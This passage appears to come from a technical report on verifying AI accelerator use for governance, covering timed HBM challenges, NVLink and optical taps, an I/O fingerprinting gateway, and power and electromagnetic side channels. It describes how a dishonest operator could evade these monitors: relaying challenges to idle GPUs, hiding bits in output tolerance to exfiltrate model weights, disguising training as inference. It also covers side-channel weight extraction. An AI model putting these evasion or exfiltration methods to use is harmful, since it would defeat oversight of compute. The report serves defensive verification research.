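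A successful wipe shows that the random data displaced the memory's previous contents, but not what those contents were or what the accelerator had done with them. The prover could also move the hidden data to the host's memory or a storage drive before the wipe and bring it back afterwards. Moving 10 gigabytes over PCIe takes only 0.16 seconds each way. A verifier would therefore have to wipe all the memory within reach or watch every link during the wipe. Even then, the hash does not prove that the random data was in HBM, since the accelerator could compute the hash from a copy elsewhere.

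### Timed challenges

The processor can read HBM about fifty times faster than it can fetch data over PCIe. A verifier can use this difference by making the accelerator itself process the data within a time limit.

Monfared, Ganji and colleagues tested this idea on an H100 in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026). They assumed that the verifier could trust neither the GPU nor its host. They first placed 60 gigabytes of random data in HBM. At a random moment within the next two minutes, the verifier sent fresh random numbers. The GPU had to combine them with the stored data and return a single hash, and the verifier checked both the hash and how long the GPU took to return it.

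The calculation uses Argon2id, a function designed for protecting passwords. It needs a lot of memory and chooses where to read next from the results so far, so the GPU cannot easily fetch the data in advance. If the data is somewhere other than HBM, the extra delay is roughly:

ΔT ≈ S / B

Here S is the amount of data that must cross PCIe and B is the link speed. For 60 gigabytes at 64 gigabytes per second, the delay would be about 0.94 seconds. Reading the same data from HBM takes as little as 18 milliseconds.

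In 550 measurements, Monfared and colleagues found a timing gap of more than 350 milliseconds between data in HBM and data in the host's memory. The gap is smaller than the rough formula predicts for the full 60 gigabytes, but large enough to tell the two cases apart easily. They remained distinct when the GPU read through the data beforehand and when the verifier sent the challenge from a remote machine.

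They also ran language models on the GPU during the test. Qwen2.5-72B, which has 72 billion weights, did not fit alongside the 60 gigabytes of test data, so some of the data spilled into the host's memory. The GPU responded visibly later than with smaller models.

This suits a verifier who wants to keep an accelerator idle or restrict it to small models, but it does not work for the 70-gigabyte example, because the test data leaves only 20 gigabytes for everything else. In principle, the declared weights could serve as the test data. The verifier would then need a copy of the model, kept in a secure facility that the prover trusts, to compute the expected hash.

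Monfared and colleagues also gave GPUs three other kinds of challenge that measure how busy the processor is: hash puzzles, long chains of calculations that must run in order, and multiplications of very large matrices. All three took longer when a language model was running on the same GPU. But these challenges have to run continuously, and the hash puzzles and calculation chains noticeably slowed the models. The memory test occupied memory but had a negligible effect on speed and power over ten minutes.

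The results are promising but do not yet provide a working check. Monfared and colleagues did not set a time limit for passing the test or measure how often it would fail an honest prover or pass a dishonest one. They describe their measurements as indicators rather than proof.

A correct and prompt answer is good evidence that the 60 gigabytes of test data were quickly accessible when the challenge arrived. Moving the data out between challenges would be risky because the prover cannot predict when the next one will come or what it will ask for. But the verifier learns nothing about what the processor reads or writes in the other 20 gigabytes. That traffic could total 200 terabytes in one minute.

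The prover could also get help from another accelerator. Monfared and colleagues propose using small rounding differences to check that the answer came from the right model of GPU, but these differences cannot distinguish one H100 from another. A prover could forward the challenge to an idle H100 that holds the test data and relay its answer with little delay. It could also keep the data in a neighbour's HBM and fetch it over NVLink, which would take about 0.13 seconds at peak speed instead of 0.94. To rule this out, a verifier would have to challenge all the accelerators at once, so that none was free to answer for another.

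## NVLink: watching traffic between accelerators

A prover that uses a neighbouring accelerator's memory has to reach it over NVLink, Nvidia's direct link between accelerators. A monitor on NVLink could record what accelerators send one another, but not what each one reads from its own memory.

### What crosses the link

Accelerators exchange data because many models are too large for a single accelerator or would run too slowly on one. The data they exchange depends on how the developer divides the work.

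One common method splits every layer. Suppose a layer multiplies its input x by weights W. Each of two accelerators holds half of the weights and works on the matching half of the input:

xW = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂

The first accelerator computes x₁W₁ and the second computes x₂W₂. Neither partial result is useful alone, so the accelerators exchange them over NVLink and add them. The weights stay in each accelerator's HBM.

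A developer can also place successive layers on different accelerators, each of which passes its activations to the next. Some models contain many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026), in *Nvidia*, describe how each token's activations go to the chosen experts, on whichever accelerators hold them, and the results return before the next layer. In training, several copies of a model often process different data and exchange gradients so that they all update their weights in the same way.

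These exchanges are much smaller than the memory traffic. Take a model with 70 billion 8-bit weights and 80 layers, which represents each token as 8,192 numbers of 2 bytes each. If eight accelerators share every layer, they typically have to add partial results twice per layer. For each token, each accelerator sends at least:

80 × 2 × 8,192 × 2 bytes = 2.6 megabytes

Meanwhile, the accelerator reads its 8.75-gigabyte share of the weights from HBM, over 3,000 times the NVLink traffic. But one pass through the weights can serve many users at once, while NVLink traffic grows with every token. If a verifier knows how the prover split the model, NVLink volume may therefore be a better measure than HBM volume of how much text the prover processed.

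The contents of the traffic are even more useful. Cankaya (2026), in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, points out that a block of activations or gradients contains so many numbers that it is effectively unique to one computation. A verifier could capture a random block and re-run the declared work to check whether it produces the same numbers.

Some workloads barely use NVLink. The 70-gigabyte model running on a single H100 sends nothing to other accelerators, and a prover could run thousands of separate copies. Training a small set of added weights needs only occasional exchanges. For 100 million added weights at 2 bytes each, the gradients are 200 megabytes, which an H100 can send in about half a millisecond. Low NVLink traffic is therefore reasonable evidence that nobody is training a model too large for one accelerator, but not that the accelerators are idle.

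### The path through an NVL72 rack

An NVL72 rack joins 72 accelerators into one NVLink group. The accelerators sit in 18 compute trays, with nine switch trays in the middle of the rack. Data leaves the processor die, passes through the package's solder balls and crosses the tray's circuit board to a connector at the back. A copper cable carries it to a switch tray, where a switch chip sends it down another cable to the destination accelerator.

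LightCounting gives each accelerator 18 NVLink ports and each switch tray two switch chips. Each port has two lanes in each direction, at 200 gigabits per second per lane. With one cable for each lane in each direction, the rack needs:

72 × 18 × 2 × 2 = 5,184 cables

ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA GB300 NVLink Switch Tray at NVIDIA GTC 2025* shows the switch tray's connectors for the four cartridges that hold these cables. The trays plug into the cartridges as they slide into the rack.

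Each accelerator has one port connected to each of the 18 switch chips. A tap on one switch chip would therefore capture some traffic from every accelerator in the rack, but only about an eighteenth of the total if the accelerators spread their data evenly across the chips.

The accelerators can send each other about 65 terabytes per second, so copying all the traffic at full rate would take 648 optical links of 800 gigabits per second each.

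Nvidia chose copper to save power. In a speech quoted in SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia's Optical Boogeyman*, chief executive Jensen Huang said optical connections would have used 20 kilowatts per rack. That is about a sixth of the 123.6 kilowatts that SemiAnalysis' *GB200 Hardware Architecture* estimates for the whole rack.

### Why a copper lane cannot simply be split

On a DDR5 bus, a few resistors can divert enough current for a logic analyser to read. An NVLink lane is much harder to tap this way. It belongs to the "224G" class, named for its raw speed in gigabits per second, and uses four voltage levels, like GDDR6X, so each symbol carries two bits. At that speed, a symbol lasts less than 9 picoseconds, during which the signal travels under 2 millimetres.

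The signal also fades badly on the way. Engineers measure the loss in decibels (dB):

loss = 20 × log₁₀(voltage sent ÷ voltage received)

According to Cankaya, a 224G receiver may have to correct for up to 45 dB of loss, which reduces the voltage to about 1/180 of its original value. The loss is worst for the fastest changes in the signal, so neighbouring symbols also blur together. The receiver has to digitise the incoming waveform and reverse the distortion mathematically before it can tell the four levels apart.

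A simple splitter that divides the signal equally would halve the voltage again, a further loss of 6 dB. A smaller branch would take less from the main signal, but would give the monitor a weaker copy and could still cause reflections. Cankaya concludes that a tap on copper must recover and digitise the signal itself, and considers two places to do this.

| | Modified switch chip | Retimer with a monitoring output |
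|---|---|---|
| Where the bits become readable | Between the switch's input and output ports | Inside the retimer, after it corrects the signal |
| Added delay | None on the normal path | About 60 nanoseconds per hop in current retimers, probably more at 224G |
| Whose cooperation it needs | The switch maker, which for NVLink is Nvidia | A retimer maker |
| Time before manufacturing could begin | At least a year | At least a year |

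A switch chip already turns incoming signals into bits to forward them. Its designer could add a circuit that copies a sample of the traffic to a separate monitoring port. Cankaya expects this to take very little extra silicon, about as much as the test circuits that chips already contain. But only Nvidia can modify its switch chips, and the verifier would have to trust the modified chips, since they could be designed to omit selected traffic from the copy.

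A retimer is a chip partway along a link that recovers the bits from a weakened signal and sends them on in a fresh signal. Standard retimers do not pass the recovered bits to anything else, so the manufacturer would have to add an output. Cankaya names Credo's Blue Heron as a 224G retimer due to enter production in the third quarter of 2026. Retimers would also need power, cooling and space in a rack designed around passive cables.

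He describes the added delay as significant. In the 70-billion-weight example, each of the 160 additions per token involves at least one trip to a switch and one back. Retimers on both hops would add:

160 × 2 × 60 nanoseconds = 19 microseconds per token

Eight accelerators with the H100's memory bandwidth would take at least 2.6 milliseconds to read the weights, so this would slow them by less than 1%. The slowdown would be greater with faster memory, or if each addition took several trips.

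Encryption could make either tap less useful. According to Cankaya, Nvidia plans to extend confidential computing across its processors, accelerators and NVLink, with keys that even the operator cannot obtain. Then the prover could not decrypt recorded traffic for an inspection. Google, Amazon and AMD do not encrypt the links between their accelerators.

### Splitting light between racks

Copper works at these speeds only over a few metres, so connections between racks usually run over optical fibre. They form a separate network, normally InfiniBand or Ethernet, with much less bandwidth than NVLink. Converge Digest's *NVLink 6 becomes the backbone of Rubin rack-scale AI architecture* gives each accelerator in Nvidia's Vera Rubin generation 3.6 terabytes per second of NVLink bandwidth, or 1.8 in each direction. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* gives 1.6 terabits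 (0.2 terabytes) per second for the network between racks.

Passive splitters work on these links in principle. A 90/10 splitter leaves 90% of the light in the working link and sends 10% to the monitor. For optical power, the loss to the working link is:

−10 × log₁₀(0.9) = 0.46 dB

Imperfections and joints can add about 0.3 dB of loss. The budget for a typical 400-gigabit link of this kind is about 3 dB, and four connectors at 0.35 dB each use 1.4 dB of it. The splitter fits within the budget but leaves less than 1 dB for dirt, ageing lasers and everything else.

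The monitor has the opposite problem of receiving very little light. The next table uses Cankaya's figures for a 400-gigabit link and gives power in dBm (decibels relative to one milliwatt), so −10 dBm is a tenth of a milliwatt. The last row assumes a sensitive laboratory receiver that needs −9.7 dBm.

| | 90/10 splitter | 95/5 splitter |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the working link | Up to about 0.8 dB | Up to about 0.5 dB |
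| Power reaching the monitor | −10 to −7 dBm | −13 to −10 dBm |
| Margin at the monitor | −0.3 to +2.7 dB | −3.3 to −0.3 dB |

A 90/10 splitter usually gives the monitor enough light, while a 95/5 splitter requires a more sensitive detector. Cankaya still prefers 95/5 because it takes less light from the working link. He cites measurements from Meta's data centres, where received power varied widely and some links were already weak. He expects even half a decibel of extra loss to cause measurably more failures across a large installation, and a brief fault on one link can interrupt a training run on thousands of accelerators.

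More sensitive detectors called avalanche photodiodes could solve the problem at this speed. For links with twice the speed per lane, the best simple receiver Cankaya found needs −4.8 dBm, more than either splitter would deliver, so the monitor would probably have to amplify the light. It is not yet clear whether the amplified signal would be clean enough to read.

Many shorter links use multimode fibre, which is cheaper but less suited to a splitter because it leaves even less power to spare and has no suitable amplifier. A verifier would probably have to replace the fibre and the optical transceivers (the modules that convert between electrical signals and light) on those links. Google's TPU groups send light both ways along a single fibre, so a tap would also have to separate the two directions, which loses more power.

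### What network taps would cost

Cankaya estimates that taps on the optical links between accelerators would cost about 0.2% to 1.5% of the data centre's total cost. The lower figure comes from a group of 256 H100s with 256 optical links to the rest of the data centre, each carrying 400 gigabits per second in each direction. Together the links can carry about 205 terabits per second, far too much to store.

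He therefore proposes putting a splitter on every link but recording from only one at a time. An optical switch would pick the link at random and pass its light to a reprogrammable chip, which would timestamp and hash the data. The prover could not tell which link the monitor was recording. Sampling 0.01% of the traffic would produce about 20 gigabits per second, which one chip can handle.

The equipment would cost about $25,000, mostly for the optical switch, the chip and any amplification. Cankaya values the 256 accelerators and their share of the building at $12 million, based on an estimate of $9.3 billion for xAI's 200,000-GPU Colossus 1. The taps would cost about 0.2% of that $12 million, or more if the verifier has to replace transceivers.

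Taps on the connection to the outside world would be much cheaper, at under 0.01%, because text takes up so little space. The 256 accelerators in the same example generate about 385,000 tokens per second, which is only 0.77 gigabits per second even if the data centre wraps each token in 250 bytes of formatting. A data centre the size of Colossus 1 would send about 600 gigabits per second. Cankaya multiplies this by 100 to allow for other traffic and still estimates that the equipment would cost only $885,000.

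These figures are estimates for parts only and leave out the physical security needed to stop the prover from running an extra cable around the tap. Supply could also be a problem. With one optical switch for every 256 accelerators, 100 million H100-equivalents would need about 390,000 switches, but the industry made about 10,000 in 2023.

### A gateway for the outside connection

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026, ICML) sets out a detailed design for a gateway on the data centre's outside connection. The gateway sits just inside the point where the data centre removes ordinary internet encryption, and everything that enters or leaves has to pass through it.

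Hashing the traffic alone would not be enough, because a prover could hide messages in details that an auditor cannot check later. The prover could encode them in freely chosen header values, such as port numbers, or in the gaps between packets. The gateway therefore overwrites those header values with random ones and releases packets on a fixed schedule. It then hashes the contents and sends only the hashes to the verifier.

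Whoever chose the random values could use them to send hidden messages, so the two parties generate them together. Each party's device commits to a number without revealing it. Both then reveal their numbers, and the gateway combines them. Neither party can control the result if the other's number is random.

Passive splitters let each party check the gateway's work. The prover receives a copy of every hash that goes to the verifier and can recompute it from its own records. The two parties therefore don't need a processor that they both trust.

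The verifier later challenges a random sample of the hashes. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 challenges have a 96% chance of finding at least one. Each hash must cover enough text, because a verifier could identify a single token by hashing all 200,000 or so tokens in the vocabulary and comparing the results, much as the TEE.fail researchers matched ciphertexts. Cankaya and colleagues suggest grouping at least ten tokens per hash.

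The largest remaining leak is in the model's answers. Small rounding differences mean that an auditor who re-runs a model may not get exactly the same output, so the check has to tolerate some variation. A prover could use that tolerance to hide about 0.1 bits in each token. For 200,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens per second, this gives:

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 megabits per second

At that rate, the prover could exfiltrate a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case in which the prover controls every answer. Software that reproduces outputs exactly would remove most of the leak, but the prover could still send data much more slowly by faking hardware failures and encoding the data in their timing. Cankaya and colleagues estimate this channel's capacity at about one kilobit per day, or about 125 letters of text.

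The gateway makes it hard to get results out, but it does not stop hidden computation inside. If the forbidden job produces only a short answer, 125 letters may be enough to carry it. The prover can also hide instructions in the incoming traffic, which the design does not restrict. Cankaya and colleagues have not yet tested the gateway in hardware, and it depends on inspectors making sure the building has no other connection.

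### Larger groups, and optics closer to the chip

The outside connection becomes more important to a verifier as NVLink groups grow. An H100 server joins eight accelerators, an NVL72 rack joins 72, and Nvidia's planned Kyber rack will join 144, still with copper. ServeTheHome reports that Kyber replaces the cable cartridges with a rigid board, so a retimer could no longer go between the cables and the trays.

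More work can then finish inside a rack. The GB200 NVL72 has 13.5 terabytes of HBM, according to Cankaya. A model with a trillion 8-bit weights takes up one terabyte, so the rack could run it for many users without sending intermediate results over an optical link. Training needs more memory, often about 16 bytes per weight, but a model with 500 billion weights would still fit. Training such a model from scratch would take 72 accelerators a very long time, though adapting an already trained one could be practical.

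Optical connections do not solve this problem if the group is large enough. Google's TPU groups can exceed 9,000 accelerators, and Cankaya warns that a frontier training run could finish inside one group without its traffic reaching a tap on the links between groups.

Nvidia is also moving optical transceivers from the front of the network switch, where they conventionally plug in, into the same package as the switch chip. This design is called co-packaged optics. *Lambda connects 10,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs with NVIDIA photonics switches* (Rojas, 2026) describes a large installation in Quebec, announced in November, that uses optical switches to connect NVL72 racks to one another. The NVLink connections inside each rack are still copper.

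With this arrangement, a technician could still insert a splitter in the fibre outside the switch, but a verifier could no longer replace a plug-in transceiver with one that better tolerates a tap.

Optical NVLink will probably appear first between racks. Nvidia originally used the name NVL576 for a single copper rack, but its new NVL576 connects eight racks of 72 accelerators each. Patel and colleagues expect the new system to use copper within each rack and co-packaged optics between racks, and think Nvidia will build only a small number of these systems for testing. A splitter might then reach some NVLink traffic for the first time, but only traffic between racks.

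The plans are not settled. *NVIDIA Rubin Ultra開発中止の真相* (大原, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say Nvidia cancelled the original Rubin Ultra accelerator after prototypes failed. Huang has said that a group of 1,152 accelerators from the later Feynman generation, due in 2028, will use co-packaged optics throughout. But Patel and colleagues still expect copper within each rack, because the optics are expensive and difficult to manufacture.

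If Huang is right, NVLink traffic could leave each accelerator's package as light, and splitters might be able to copy traffic inside the rack as well. The monitor would have to read very fast lanes from a small share of the light. It would also have to handle far more data. In *Nvidia CPO roadmap positions TSMC COUPE for next AI infrastructure wave*, Chen (2026) puts the bandwidth of a Feynman rack at over a petabyte per second, about eight times that of an NVL72.

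## Power rails and electromagnetic emissions

A job that fits on one accelerator may produce little traffic on PCIe and none on NVLink, but running it still draws power. That power comes from outside the package, so a verifier can measure it without reaching the memory bus.

### The route into the package

In a large AI rack, power supplies typically convert mains electricity to direct current at about 50 volts. Regulators on the accelerator's board then step this down to the voltages that the chips need, sometimes with an intermediate stage at 12 volts. The processor runs at less than 1 volt, and a lower voltage takes more current to deliver the same power:

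current = power ÷ voltage

An H100 SXM that draws 700 watts takes 14 amps at 50 volts. If all of that power reached the processor at 0.8 volts, the current would be 875 amps. The power lost as heat in copper grows with the square of the current, so designers put the final regulators very close to the package. From there, the current crosses the circuit board and enters the package through its solder balls.

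The HBM gets its power in the same way but needs different voltages than the processor does, so it has its own supply lines, called rails. HBM3 takes 1.1 volts for most of its circuits, 0.4 volts for signals and 1.8 volts for opening rows.

A current sensor at the output of the 1.1-volt regulator might measure the current drawn by the memory and little else. Someone would have to confirm this for each type of board, because accelerator makers rarely publish their circuit diagrams. An H100's five stacks probably share their rails, so the sensor would measure their combined current. The same rail may also power part of the processor, such as the circuits that drive the HBM lines.

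Some boards already report on several rails separately. PC2's *Power and Energy Measurements of FPGAs and AMD GPUs*, a guide from a computing centre at Paderborn University, shows readings from an FPGA card with DDR memory. They include both voltage and current for the FPGA's core, but only voltage for the memory. Voltage alone is not enough to calculate the memory's power, because a regulator holds the voltage nearly constant whatever the memory is doing.

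### From watts to bytes

Moving data costs energy, so the power on the memory rails rises with traffic. In the simplest model:

P = P₀ + E × B

Here P₀ is the power that the memory uses when idle, E is the energy per bit and B is the number of bits moved per second. A common rule of thumb for HBM is about 4 picojoules per bit, though the true figure varies with the generation and manufacturer. Unlike the 0.29 picojoules for the interface circuits, it includes retrieving the data from the DRAM dies. At an H100's peak memory bandwidth:

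26.8 terabits per second × 4 picojoules per bit = 107 watts

At 3 picojoules per bit the result would be 80 watts, and at 5 it would be 134.

A verifier would use the formula to estimate bandwidth from measured power. If the memory draws 60 watts, of which 20 is idle power, the other 40 watts correspond to 10 terabits per second, or 37% of the peak. To find E for a given accelerator, the verifier could run test programs that move known amounts of data and fit a line to the measured energy. Holtmann (2025) took this approach in a bachelor's thesis on the energy that GPUs use for arithmetic and memory transfers.

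The answer would still be approximate, because E depends on how the accelerator uses its memory. Opening a row takes about the same energy whether the processor then reads all of it or only 32 bytes, so scattered reads use more energy per bit than sequential ones. E also depends on the values being transferred, because a data line uses less energy when consecutive bits are the same. A prover could exploit both effects to make its traffic look heavier or lighter.

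Even a perfect estimate would give only the rate of traffic, because reading any address takes about the same energy and a single current combines the activity of all 5,120 data lines. An accelerator that reads a 70-gigabyte model 48 times a second moves as much data as one that reads a 35-gigabyte model 96 times a second, and both would use about 107 watts on memory. A training job with the same total of reads and writes could draw similar power.

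These workloads might still differ in timing. One pass takes about 21 milliseconds for the larger model and half that for the smaller one. If power changes briefly between passes, a fast enough sensor could distinguish the two workloads.

### What capacitors hide

Memory traffic changes far faster than a regulator can respond. Designers therefore surround the package with capacitors, which store charge and release it when demand jumps. The time t that they can cover depends on their total capacitance C, the voltage drop ΔV that the chip tolerates and the sudden extra current ΔI:

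t = C × ΔV ÷ ΔI

For example, capacitors totaling 1 millifarad, with a permitted voltage drop of 20 millivolts, could supply an extra 50 amps for 0.4 microseconds. An H100's HBM can move 1.3 megabytes in that time. A sensor on the regulator's side of the capacitors would record only the average over that period, so individual reads and writes would not be visible.

Each earlier stage smooths the power further. Rack supplies store enough energy to keep running through an interruption of 10 or 20 milliseconds, and this stored energy also hides most faster changes from a meter at the wall. The next table gives rough sampling rates, each of which is either the rate beyond which a faster sensor would gain little or a rate researchers have used.

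| Sensor position | What it measures | Samples per second |
|---|---|---|
| Wall or rack supply | A whole computer or rack | 1 to 100 |
| Accelerator's built-in sensor | One accelerator | Up to tens |
| Power cable to the board | One accelerator | Tens of thousands to 10 million |
| Regulator output | One rail | About 1 million |
| Magnetic probe beside the capacitors | Fast currents near the chip | 5 to 20 billion |

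The capacitors in the last row smooth the power by supplying the fast currents themselves, and those currents create magnetic fields. A probe held next to a capacitor can therefore pick up changes that never reach the power cable.

### Recognising training from the power cable

In the most relevant experiment, described in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a Rogowski coil around the wires of the power cable of an Nvidia H200 NVL, a data-centre GPU with HBM. The coil is a flexible loop that detects changes in current from their magnetic field, without anyone cutting the cable. They made five-second recordings at 10 million samples per second.

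They made 930 recordings of 17 language models, with 4 to 21 billion weights, and 25 non-AI workloads, such as sorting and copying data. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, classified each recording as training, inference or non-AI work. It was right 97% of the time on models absent from its training data, whereas always guessing the most common class would have been right 55% of the time. Cutting the sampling rate to 38,000 samples per second reduced the accuracy only to 94.6%, because nearly all the useful signal lay below 20 kilohertz.

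The best clue was the optimizer update, the step in training that changes the weights. It involves heavy memory traffic but little arithmetic, which leaves much of the processor waiting for data. The GPU's total power therefore falls just when its memory is probably busiest, and a verifier who used total power to measure memory traffic would wrongly conclude that traffic had dropped. A second sensor on the HBM rail might show memory power rising as total power fell, which would be a more distinctive sign of an update than either reading alone.

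The coil also could not have supplied the power figure for the calculation above, because it responds only to changes faster than about 34 cycles per second and does not register steady current. Estimating traffic from power would require a different sensor, such as a 0.1-milliohm resistor in the supply line. If the HBM drew 107 watts at 1.1 volts, about 97 amps would flow through the resistor, producing a measurable 9.7 millivolts and wasting just under a watt.

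#### Attempts to disguise training

Gargiulo and Kulp also played the part of a dishonest operator, who changes the training program to make it resemble inference. They tried four methods and made 680 more recordings:

- splitting the optimizer update into small pieces, with inference in between
- throttling the work
- diluting ordinary training with decoy inference
- diluting LoRA, a common way to train a small set of added weights, with decoy inference

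The table shows how often the classifier recognised the disguised training. In the "prepared" column, it had learned from examples of the other three methods but not the one being tested. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, and the last column covers four of the models.

| Disguise | Unprepared classifier | Prepared classifier | Training speed lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split updates | 100% | 100% | 28–56% |
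| Throttling | 74–92% | 100% | 39–42% |
| Diluted training | 80–100% | 99–100% | 48–56% |
| Diluted LoRA | 30–74% | 48–88% | 34–69% |

Diluted LoRA was the hardest to catch because the update took up only about 1% of each recording. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore added a rule that looks for one brief drop in the current:

depth of dip = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average ÷ median level)

The dip for diluted LoRA typically had a depth of 0.68, so the signal fell to about a third of its usual level. The rule relabelled a recording as training if the dip was deep enough and consisted mainly of slow changes. This raised the prepared classifier's detection rate to 98–100%, but caused some false alarms on recordings not used to set the threshold.

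These are strong results for a single cable, but the test favoured the verifier in two ways. Every training recording contained at least one complete optimizer update. A prover could go much longer between updates, and a random five-second recording would then usually miss them. The inference workloads also processed existing text without generating new tokens. Generating tokens can leave the processor waiting for memory, much as an optimizer update does, so ordinary chatbot traffic might trigger the rule for dips. All the recordings came from one GPU, and Gargiulo and Kulp say their four disguises are not a comprehensive test.

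#### The accelerator's own sensors

A verifier could read the sensors built into Nvidia GPUs instead of installing a probe. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) sampled nine built-in readings once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and PCIe traffic. They collected about 117 GPU-hours of data from nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. Their classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. On one desktop, they also compared the reported power with readings from a smart plug at the wall.

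They spent five rounds inventing disguises and retraining the classifier. Excluding attacks designed with knowledge of its inner workings, the classifier caught an average of 95% of training disguised by methods it had not seen before. Its worst result was again on diluted LoRA, where it caught only 43% when the attacker had that knowledge.

False alarms could be a bigger problem in a large data centre. The classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of 30-second windows that contained no training. At that rate, an accelerator running inference all day would produce 88 false alarms in 2,880 windows. A verifier would have to raise the threshold or look for patterns over hours. The errors might cluster in a few unusual workloads.

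The prover also controls the software that the readings pass through, so it could replay a recording from a permitted job. Rahman and Tajdari say their results depend on hardware that protects the sensors and signs their readings. One of the nine readings, memory utilisation, measures the share of time the GPU spends reading or writing its memory. An independent sensor on the HBM rail could expose a false value for this reading.

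Power traces can also help identify a model. *Energon* (2025) recorded the power draw of an Nvidia A40, a data-centre card with GDDR memory, for 120 seconds while it ran different language models. The traces differed with the number of layers and attention heads (the parts of a layer that relate words to one another). An observer who already has traces of likely models could look for a match, though a prover could disguise one model as another by adding extra computation.

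### Listening near the chip and across the room

Electromagnetic probes have recovered much finer details than power meters, mostly from small devices. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) extracted weights from two Nvidia Jetson computers, which manufacturers put into products such as cameras and drones. They removed the heatsink, placed a magnetic probe between capacitors on the board and took 10 billion samples per second. They could not detect the weights at rates below 5 billion samples per second.

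The researchers already knew the network's design and its inputs. For each unknown weight, they tried every plausible value, predicted how many bits would change inside the processor, and compared the predictions with the recordings. The correct value gave the best match after up to 20 million recordings. On one device, collecting them took ten days.

Once the recordings were ready, each 8-bit weight took about five minutes to extract. At that rate, a single computer would need roughly 670,000 years to recover a model with 70 billion weights. Many computers could share the work, but the attack is still far from copying a large model. The attack detected activity in the processor's registers and did not recover traffic on the memory bus.

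Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) improved the method in a follow-up study, *Kraken*, by modelling the combined activity of 32 parallel threads instead of one. They recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small network on a Jetson. They then placed an antenna up to a metre from an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, with glass in between, and could count the tokens a language model generated. In a proof of concept, they also ranked the possible values of a few weights, with the correct value at or near the top, but this took 2 million recordings and assumed they knew the neighbouring weights. They call this long-range attack impractical for now and say metal shielding would stop it.

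Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026) show the clearest link between emissions and memory in *Peering Inside the Black-Box*. A GPU's clocks and regulators constantly emit weak radio signals. The researchers found that memory accesses change the strength of these signals, much as a voice changes the strength of an AM broadcast. They trained their software on records of memory activity, which were easy to collect, then adapted it to radio recordings.

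In tests on five consumer GPUs, the software identified the layers with 97.6% accuracy and their settings, such as filter sizes, with 94.0%. It worked from up to six metres away. An earlier study, *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (Maia, Xiao and colleagues, 2022), recovered network designs with a cheap magnetic sensor, but the sensor had to sit right beside the GPU's power cable.

These long-range results probably do not carry over to HBM. A longer wire usually makes a better antenna, and HBM's wires are much shorter than the memory wires on a consumer GPU. They also sit under silicon and a metal cooling plate. A server holds several accelerators in a metal case, so an antenna in the aisle would receive a faint mixture of their signals. None of the researchers using antennas or magnetic probes faced an operator trying to mislead them.

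### Checking one signal against another

Power measurements are most useful for catching claims that conflict with other evidence. If a prover says an accelerator was idle but its memory rail drew 80 watts, either the claim or the measurement is wrong. The prover can easily make an idle accelerator look busy by running pointless work, but making a busy one look idle would require slowing the work down or bringing in power by a route that the sensor does not cover.

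Power is much weaker evidence about which job was running. Baker and colleagues treat power meters and similar sensors as one of six possible layers of verification, partly because inspectors could fit them to existing hardware. But a verifier must predict the reading that the declared job would produce on the declared machines, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem. The prediction has to be precise enough that a forbidden job would not fit within its margin of error.

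Petrie and Aarne cite an existing prototype of a guarantee processor, which relies on high-resolution power measurements, as an example of a monitor that could be added to an accelerator after manufacture. They would put the guarantee processor in a secure, tamper-evident enclosure to make it harder for a prover to move the sensor to another accelerator or run a cable around it. Gargiulo and Kulp expect a regulator to need regular access to the site.

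A prover might accept a slow power sensor more readily than a tap that copies its data. A rate of 38,000 samples a second was enough to recognise training on the H200, but the probe that recovered weights from a Jetson needed at least 5 billion, over 100,000 times as many. The two sides could agree on a sensor that physically cannot record the faster changes. Its raw readings might still reveal something about a model's design, so the prover would probably want them to stay on site.

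The sensor could also strengthen the other checks. A tap on PCIe records when the host launches work, and the accelerator's power should change moments later. If the prover fed the tap old traffic from a permitted job, the launch times in that traffic would no longer match the changes in power.

Power measurements could also expose a prover that forwards a timed memory challenge to an idle accelerator. Reading 60 gigabytes from an H100's HBM at full speed should add roughly 107 watts to its memory power for 18 milliseconds. If the answer arrives without that rise, another accelerator probably did the reading. The prover could fake the rise with dummy reads, but those would take memory bandwidth away from the job it is trying to hide.

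## Redesign: a monitor inside the HBM stack

Power sensors and taps on PCIe and NVLink give only indirect evidence of what an accelerator does with its own memory. To record the memory traffic itself, a monitor has to be inside the package, so a manufacturer has to build it in. Petrie, in *Guaranteeable Memory*, proposes a way to do this. He presented the idea at ICML's *Workshop on Technical AI Governance* (2025), part of a leading machine-learning conference. He would place a small open-source chip, which he calls a guarantee chiplet, beneath the HBM stacks. (A chiplet is a small die designed to share a package with others.)

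All data moving between the processor and an HBM stack passes through the base die at the bottom of the stack. The base die already receives each bit and sends it on, so a monitor there could copy the bit after the die receives it. Unlike an external probe, the monitor would not add load to the wires from the processor.

A manufacturer could put the monitor on a separate die under the existing base die or in the base die itself. A separate die would be easier for inspectors to compare with its published design, but it would make the stack taller and need its own through-silicon vias for every signal. A monitor in the base die would avoid the extra height but share silicon with the memory maker's proprietary circuits. For monitors built into any larger chip, Petrie and Aarne suggest a dedicated block whose design the manufacturer can publish even if the rest of the chip stays secret.

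Petrie gives several reasons for placing the verifier under the HBM stack. The verifier would not have to trust the main processor. The same chiplet could work with accelerators from several companies, because they all use the HBM standard. Its position would also make it hard to tamper with.

### What the monitor would record

Petrie lists three kinds of evidence the chiplet could collect: snapshots of memory, the instructions the GPU runs, and random checks of computations and data transfers.

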